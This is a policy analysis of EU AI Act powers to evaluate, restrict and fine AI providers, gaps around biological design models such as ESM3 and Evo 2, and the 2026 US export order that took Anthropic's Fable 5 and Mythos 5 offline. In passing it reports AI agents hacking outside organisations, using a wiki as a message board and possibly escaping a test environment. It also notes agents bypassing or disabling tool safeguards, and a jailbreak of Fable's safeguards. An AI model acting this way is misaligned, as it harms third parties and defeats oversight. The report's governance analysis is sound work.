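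If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, and in that case the article does not require it to request information first. An urgent warning about a pathogen could therefore lead directly to testing.

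The procedural rules in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of July 2026 determine how thorough that testing can be. The Commission can require access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, and this access can exceed what the company's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Refusals and filters could well count as such constraints, in which case evaluators could insist on testing the model both with and without its safeguards.

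The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, which would help keep the test questions secret from the developer as well as the public.

Few people can carry out such tests. SecureBio (2026) reports that the AI Office chose it in February to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. When the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model, it must consider their ties to the provider, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects the credibility of the result, but it may also exclude some of the people who know the models best, because biosecurity evaluators often work for the large developers.

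### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 gives the EU the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the July 2026 rules add a version for urgent cases. The conditions differ by measure.

| Measure | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request that the provider comply with its general duties (Articles 53 and 54) | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Request that the provider reduce a risk | The same, and an evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
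| Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Order interim measures, which can include keeping the model off the market | Urgency, a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest, and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act |

Oddly, the text attaches an extra condition to the milder request to reduce a risk but none to a request for withdrawal. Read literally, it would let the Commission request withdrawal without having evaluated the model. Doing so would be unwise except in an emergency, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a provider would argue in court that a lesser step was enough.

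The standard of "serious and substantiated concern" requires less than proof. The 13% chance of a twofold uplift in the 2025 laboratory trial proves little, but the Commission might argue that the same chance would be a serious concern for a task closer to causing a pandemic. No court has yet decided how much evidence the standard requires.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, so the definitions have to be adapted to models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling one means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model would presumably have to stop taking new European customers under a withdrawal, and also cut off existing ones under a recall. A restriction could be narrower, such as allowing only vetted laboratories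 to use a function that runs biological software. Neither withdrawal nor recall would affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Before requesting any of these measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If, during the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This seems the most likely outcome of a case about biological risk. A provider could promise stronger filters on virology requests or identity checks for certain users, and Europeans would keep access to the rest of the model. The Commission can reopen the case if the promised measures fail, the provider breaks its promises, or the risk changes significantly.

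The effect of such an agreement would depend heavily on its wording. A company that had made a binding promise to maintain "strong biological safeguards" could still block far fewer requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and argue that it had kept its promise. A promise tied to results on a named test would be easier to enforce, though the test would need regular updating.

Where there is no time for dialogue, the interim measures come closest to exclusion at market entry, because the Commission can use them to prevent a model from becoming available at all. To use them, the Commission must find both that there is a danger and, on a first look, that the provider has infringed the Act. It could point to the duty to mitigate systemic risks, which a provider breaches if it releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. If the provider had followed accepted practice and the danger was unexpected,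 an infringement would be harder to show, and the Commission might have to rely on Article 93 instead.

The legal basis for the interim measures may be open to challenge. The Act empowered the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, along with procedural safeguards for the fining proceedings. A provider could argue that a ban on offering a model goes beyond these powers. The Commission would probably respond that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models and that the new rules only set out how it can do so quickly.

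In either case, Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU law grants to sellers of other products. The authority must give exact reasons for a measure and inform the provider of its legal remedies. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to be heard before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

It is less clear whether the Commission could test a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market. A provider that had announced a launch date might find it hard to rely on that exception, while one still experimenting would have a better argument.

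### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines this as making the model available in the Union for the first time, through any channel. A company with no European office can therefore become subject to the Act by accepting European customers. The Act would achieve little if it applied only to European companies, because the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese.

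Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its obligations, and keeps copies for the authorities for ten years. The representative must also end the mandate and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the provider is violating the Act. Providers of free, open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

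The representative gives the Commission someone to contact but does not run the model and cannot switch it off, so the provider itself has to carry out a withdrawal. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission order internet companies to block a model, so if a provider ignores a request, the main sanction is a fine.

A developer can also avoid the EU rules by staying out of the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the use of its model in the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties. That company may struggle to fulfil them, because it did not train the model and may know little about the model's biological capabilities. Some developers have already withheld models from Europe, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that is not on the market.

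### The fines behind the measures

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to comply with a request for information or with a measure under Article 93, gives misleading answers, or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

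The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which would exceed the entire turnover of a start-up with €10 million in sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would presumably impose a much smaller fine in that case.

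The fine might not be enough to make the large company comply. If its EU sales were €5 billion a year, €600 million would equal about six weeks of sales. A provider that expected a withdrawal to last a year could lose less by paying the fine and keeping the model on the market. The risk would still be considerable, because the Commission could bring a new case if the provider kept refusing to comply, and customers might avoid relying on a product that the authorities had declared dangerous.

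A daily penalty would put more pressure on such a company. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in explaining how to set the amount, and the July 2026 rules also refer to them. But the sentence that grants the power to penalise mentions only fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission can impose a penalty that grows each day until the model is off the market.

Fines also take time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can ask to see the evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. National courts can enforce it, but collecting from a company with all its assets in another country would be much harder. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step of its investigation restarts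 that period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time spent in court. This gives the Commission ample time to punish past conduct but does not remove a dangerous model in the meantime, so the interim measures could matter more than the fine in an emergency.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission began using its powers within a month. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes two sets of information requests from late August 2026. One set covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other covered transparency and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

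On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not disclosed whether either company had received a formal request.

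The incidents were not biological. In one, OpenAI's agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and in another they attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In its statement, the Commission showed that it is willing to mention recall in public, but it did not indicate what it would regard as an extreme case in biology. A biological case would probably look different, because someone who used a model to plan a weapon might leave evidence only in the provider's own logs, not on other people's computers as the agents did.

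The episode also tested the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leadership had known of the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly on 5 September. A delay of that length could be serious if an incident involved a user trying to make a pathogen.

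By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, on biological or other grounds, had become public by then.

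### GovAI's proposals for biological risk

If the Commission opened a biological case, it would at first depend on what providers report. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, finds three weaknesses in that reporting. Providers use different methods, baselines and formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare models. Providers have also concentrated on the version that ordinary customers receive and paid less consistent attention to other forms of access, such as programmes for trusted users. Finally, the Office can see little of how providers monitor biological risks, pass on warnings and respond to them, before or after release.

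The second weakness could hide a large difference in risk. For example, a report could satisfy the Office even if it covered Anthropic's Fable but left out Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model. GovAI therefore includes evaluating trusted-access programmes among the five priorities in its nine recommendations.

The priority most directly relevant to exclusion is that providers should map capability thresholds to specific responses. A signatory of the Code can currently write that it will take "appropriate" measures when a model reaches a certain level. Under GovAI's proposal, it would have to specify those measures in advance. It might say that it will offer a model only to vetted laboratories if the model gives experts substantial help with a new pathogen, and that it will withdraw the model from the EU if the safeguards then fail an independent test.

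The AI Office would then need to show only that the model had reached the provider's own threshold and that the provider had not responded as promised. This would be much simpler than showing that a risk was unacceptable in general. The provider could plan for the consequences, and customers such as hospitals would know which results might cause them to lose access.

The drawback is that providers would still choose the thresholds and the responses. A company that feared having to withdraw its model could set the threshold very high or name a mild response. The Office could counter this by setting a minimum in its guidance, but it would then have to decide how much biological capability is too much, a decision the Act and the Code have so far left to providers.

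The other priorities would supply some of the evidence for that decision. GovAI wants providers to report uplift in a standard format, publish or share results on how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, and set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release. A standard format would be particularly helpful for uplift because the result depends heavily on the baseline.

GovAI belongs to the consortium that won the AI Office's contract for evaluations, so it has an inside view of the Office's needs and an interest in more evaluation work. Providers could adopt many of the recommendations immediately, but some would need new guidance from the Office or a revision of the Code.

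## Biological design models and the gap in EU law

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models may not extend to the models biologists use to design proteins and genomes. ESM3, a protein model from the US company EvolutionaryScale, is a good test case because anyone can download its smallest version. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, although they think it should.

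### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with a protein's sequence, shape and function. A user supplies partial information, such as part of a sequence or a keyword for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest.

To test ESM3, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, asked it for a new green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule that laboratories use as a marker. The model generated tens of thousands of candidates, and the team made and tested 88 of them. One unusual design glowed, though 50 times less brightly than natural proteins. A second round starting from this design produced a protein of roughly normal brightness that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known protein. ESM3 can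 therefore find working proteins far from any in nature, but someone still has to make and test them.

To assess how this ability might help an attacker, Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could ease four of them: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. If the steps are independent and a tool makes each of these four 20% more likely to succeed, the chance of completing all seven roughly doubles (1.2^4 ≈ 2.1). But that chance stays close to zero if another step is nearly impossible for the attacker.

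These ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation, not on experiments. The seven steps also treat obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step. The ratings are a reason to test such models but weak grounds for excluding one from the market.

### Whether a protein model is "general-purpose"

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products. ESM3 meets the last condition, since other software can use its predictions. The Act does not define "significant generality", and its recitals support conflicting conclusions about ESM3. Recital 98 treats models as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, and even the smallest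 ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99, however, lists only text, audio, images and video as examples of the content such models generate.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, ESM3 probably does not count as a general-purpose AI model. Their indicative test requires more than 10^23 operations of training compute and the ability either to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The Commission argues that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models that do not qualify include those built to play chess or to model weather or "physical systems".

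*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) proposes two ways to cover biological models without changing the Act. The Commission could count protein and DNA sequences as language, because the guidelines do not specify human language. It could also use paragraph 20 of the guidelines, under which a model that fails the indicative test can still qualify if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality. Hopkins argues that ESM3 communicates, stores knowledge and reasons within biology, and that even narrower models become flexible when one model's output is used as another's input.

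Qureshi and colleagues rely more on the Act's purpose. They point to its concern with weapons development and to the entry for biological sequences in Annex XIII. That entry would be odd if no biological model could qualify, but it could also refer to chatbots that handle both text and sequences.

The first argument against inclusion is that "general-purpose" has to exclude something. If performing many tasks within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and heat would qualify too. Treating protein sequences as language causes the same difficulty, because chess games can also be written as strings of symbols and the guidelines rule out chess models. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* does describe ESM-1b, an ancestor of ESM3, as "general-purpose", but only in comparison with other protein models. A developer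 that faces large fines also needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it.

Under the current text, the argument against including ESM3 is probably stronger, because the category the drafters chose fits the model poorly. That poor fit is not evidence that ESM3 is safe.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 under a broad reading of the Act and revise its guidelines to match. Hopkins prefers general guidance, because case-by-case decisions would miss any model that nobody brought to the Commission's attention. The Commission could take either step on its own, but a developer could then challenge its reading before the Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means. An amendment that let the Commission designate a biological model without first finding it general-purpose would remove the doubt, but would take much longer. Adding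 these models to the EU's export control list would restrict transfers out of the Union but not misuse inside it.

### How the models compare with the compute thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for AI models trained mainly on biological sequences, against 10^26 for others. Developers above the threshold had to report their training, security measures and safety tests to the government, but the order did not keep any model off the market. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025 as part of what the Elcano Royal Institute, in *Risk without borders*, calls a "largely hands-off" approach.

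The table compares ESM3 with Evo 2, a DNA model from the US research organisation Arc Institute. Asimov Press's *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about twice that of ESM3. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, gives a similar figure of 2.2 × 10^24 operations for Evo 2's 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion DNA letters.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Compared with 10^23 (EU general-purpose test, US order) | Compared with 10^25 (EU presumption of systemic risk) |
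|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters (size of the open version) | At most 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times below | 3,700 times below |
| ESM3, 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 4 times below | 400 times below |
| ESM3, 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | 9 times below |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | About 2 × 10^24 | About 20 times above | About 5 times below |

The largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models meet the compute criterion in the EU's test for general-purpose models but not the language criterion. The US order had no language criterion, so it would have covered both. Even if the EU accepted them as general-purpose, both would fall below the compute threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate them individually as systemic-risk models.

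The open version of ESM3 falls below every threshold. Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds 10^23 tenfold, but Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest model. The mistake matters because Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version, which an attacker could most easily obtain. Under the guidelines, that version could qualify only through the exception in paragraph 20.

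### Why size is a poor guide to danger

ESM3's best-known result, a new fluorescent protein, came from its medium-sized model, which used a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold for the EU's general-purpose test.

Further training after the main run can also matter more than size. Hayes and colleagues gave the models difficult design problems and counted how many each could solve in 128 attempts. The largest model solved 26.8%. After extra training on pairs of better and worse designs, the medium model solved 37.4%, although the largest had used about 43 times as much compute in its main training run. The same extra training raised the largest model's score to 65.5%, so size still helps. But a regulator ranking the models by compute alone would have placed the medium model with extra training below the largest model without it.

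Models trained with the same compute can also differ in capability because of their training data. Before releasing the open version, the developers removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data that related to viruses and to organisms and toxins on a US control list. They then compared it with an unfiltered model of the same size and compute on predicting the effects of mutations. Filtering lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory results from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins. An older statistical method that uses no deep learning did better than the filtered model on the viral proteins.

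Filtering weakened some abilities more than others. The open version predicted the shapes of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered one, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator would therefore have to test the ability that caused concern rather than treat the developer's removal of the data as sufficient.

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 10^21 operations might cover the open ESM3, along with many harmless models, but it would still miss a small model trained on especially sensitive data.

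### Why a market rule fits badly

Laws on market entry work best when a company sells a product and has revenue to lose. Many biological design models come from university groups that publish them for free. For example, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, released the model's parameters, code and training data. A fine based on turnover would have little effect on a laboratory with no sales, but the Act's alternative maximum of €15 million could force the laboratory to close. Thorough testing could also cost far more than training the model did.

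Releasing a model for free does not in itself exempt it from the Act, but the Act does exempt models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins thinks the largest ESM3 model falls outside this exemption because it also serves commercial customers. The open version is harder to classify. EvolutionaryScale first released it for non-commercial use only, but its website now lists the weights under an MIT licence, which also allows commercial use. The Act could therefore treat two models with the same abilities differently depending on who made them and on what terms.

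The larger ESM3 models are easier to regulate because users can reach them only through the developer's interface, which includes safety filtering. The Commission could restrict or withdraw them much as it could a chatbot, but the developer already controls access to them. The main check on the open version was a review that the developer organised itself, and no authority had to agree with its conclusion. According to Hayes and colleagues, the outside scientists unanimously found that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

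### Controlling the data instead

If a model's dangerous abilities depend heavily on data, a government could control that data before anyone trains a model on it. More than 100 researchers endorsed this general approach at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels.

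| Level | Type of data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

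At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their software to a secure computing facility, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained there on the most hazardous data would also stay at the facility. This would prevent an open release without requiring an order against a finished model.

An independent board would write the rules, which would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with public grants. Researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal. The government would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak. That exception matters because defensive work needs the same data. *ESM3*, Biohub's original announcement of the model, reports that a related model trained on coronavirus proteins flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

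Much of the relevant data is already public, so the proposal covers only newly created data and would not affect models trained on existing collections. Its value depends on whether future dangerous abilities will require new laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they will, but acknowledge that several existing models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function. If larger models can learn enough from public sequences, the restrictions would burden researchers while providing little protection.

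Producing detailed measurements takes much more money and expertise than copying a model, which takes almost none. Controlling new data could therefore slow the next generation of dangerous models, though it would not remove those that already exist. It would also need wide international agreement, because a laboratory in a country without such rules could publish the same kind of data.

### When a general-purpose model operates the tools

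EU law does cover the general-purpose models that people increasingly use to run biological tools. These models can plan and explain, but they may be poor at predicting how a particular protein behaves. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 describes how an agent, a general-purpose model that can use software and act over many steps, combines its abilities with those of a design model, which can propose a protein but cannot plan a project. The agent chooses a suitable tool, prepares the input, interprets the output and uses the result to decide what to try next.

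The pair can therefore do work that neither could do alone. An agent makes the tools usable for novices and lets experts search many more designs or link several tools together. The brief draws mainly on conversations with experts, but it also cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which agents could already handle initial steps of choosing and operating biological tools. Showing that they can complete a whole project would require more demanding tests.

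Safeguards built into one tool may fail in this combination. The Forum, citing other RAND experiments, warns that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. It recommends adding controls on the agent and the surrounding software, and monitoring series of actions, because each request may look harmless on its own.

This gives the Commission a partial way around the gap. It could require the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model with biological tools attached, and to limit the model's use of the most dangerous ones. It could not require tests of every combination, because ten general-purpose models and the 1,107 biological tools counted in an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite would already make 11,070 pairs. Evaluators would have to concentrate on the tools that add most to the risk. The duty would still not affect an expert who runs a downloaded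 design model without a chatbot.

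## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The European Commission has not yet withdrawn a model, but in June 2026 the US government took two off the market within hours. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic then switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The reported concern was a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Fable also had biology safeguards, but neither Anthropic nor the officials who described the problem mentioned a failure in those. The order came from the developer's home government, which can threaten an American company with criminal penalties. The case shows how quickly a developer's home government can remove a hosted model, but not how much biological capability would lead a government to act.

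### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. As with the later 5.2 versions, Fable was the public version and Mythos had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

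The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that they believed gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

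On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to Axios' source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

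News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The order was technically a licence requirement rather than a ban, since Anthropic could apply for permission. But individual licences are designed for identifiable transactions, such as a shipment of chips to a named buyer. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so in practice the requirement amounted to a ban.

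### Why Americans lost access too

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa would therefore need the same permission as one in Toronto, and so would Anthropic's foreign employees.

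Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from users in countries the US regards as adversaries. But a service can know where its users are without knowing their nationality. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Many people use these models through another company's software, so checking the passport of every account holder would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that the restriction could extend to any internal tool or automated agent that sends requests to the models. Anthropic would have had to rely on each business customer to identify its foreign employees and contractors. Lutnick's letter also covered exports to any destination, so an American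 customer travelling abroad might have needed a licence too.

Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, a complete shutdown was the safest way to comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted to stop everyone from using Fable, and that it used export controls knowing Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all users. The earlier demand to take the models down supports this reading. A host government that wanted to close only its own market would not face the same difficulty, because it could block users by location, whatever their nationality.

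### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Most of the government's case comes from officials who spoke after the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness". If these accounts are right, Anthropic's response to the warning mattered as much as the flaw.

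One official told Axios that the government had acted against only one developer because other companies' models did not exceed the level Mythos had set. The official said that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026), not on a phone call.

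Fear of Chinese access may have been another reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A China-linked group had also reportedly used Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this claim rests on a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised it. Still, concern about China would help explain why the order applied to foreigners. The flaw in Fable's safeguards does not, because an American could have exploited it too.

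Anthropic disputed that the flaw was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the finding as a small number of minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one example of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, gave the company some outside support. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

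This dispute involves the same problem of baselines that makes biological uplift hard to measure. Anthropic compared what Fable had revealed with what people could get from other models, and found no additional help. The administration was more concerned that a safeguard on a very capable model had failed, since a later failure might expose something worse. A regulator would face the same choice if someone got past a model's biological safeguards and obtained only textbook information. The model would have provided no uplift in that instance, but the regulator would have reason to doubt the safeguards.

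Anthropic also objected to the standard the order implied. The company believes every safeguard now in use has some narrow weakness, so recalling a model for each one "would essentially halt all new model deployments". But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing of several risks, including biological weapons.

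### Complaints about the process

Many critics accepted that a government might need to remove a dangerous model but objected to how the US government had done it. Transformer called the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials had acted after the release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They specifically mentioned open-weight models, which a letter to Anthropic could not affect.

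Kessler confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require a review. The best argument for skipping one is that a formal review takes time, and the government believed that a product already in public use had a serious flaw. But officials could have published their reasons afterwards, when speed no longer mattered. Hoefer points out that policy on fast-moving technology often starts with individual decisions like this one, which can gradually become a general rule that nobody has formally adopted.

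The economist Tyler Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote in The Free Press that the order was "the kind of move that could cripple AI progress". A shutdown of less than three weeks is unlikely to do that by itself. The more plausible danger is that developers and investors will come to expect further orders. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes this uncertainty as a "standing risk premium" on advanced AI and warns that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if doing so could trigger a recall. Losing that information would be a serious problem in biology, because regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them.

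CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the order also hurt people defending computer systems, some of whom had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and renewed their demands for AI that the EU controls.

### How the models came back

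Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Ten days later Lutnick allowed a partial return. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and government agencies regained access, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list of approved organizations at any time.

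The letter of 26 June did not mention Fable, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes some sense, because the government knew who would use Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable and try to get past its safeguards.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations. According to Sobhan, who cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to:

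- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The reported conditions do not include a test or a score, so other developers cannot tell what would lead to a similar order against them.

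Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to detect the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate for the old safeguards, the government withdrew a model that its own testers considered well protected.

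Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before releasing the model broadly. This wording is wide enough to cover biology. The promise is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request.

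### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a regulation on exports that might serve the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

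The regulation fits the order poorly because the regulation concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities give some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

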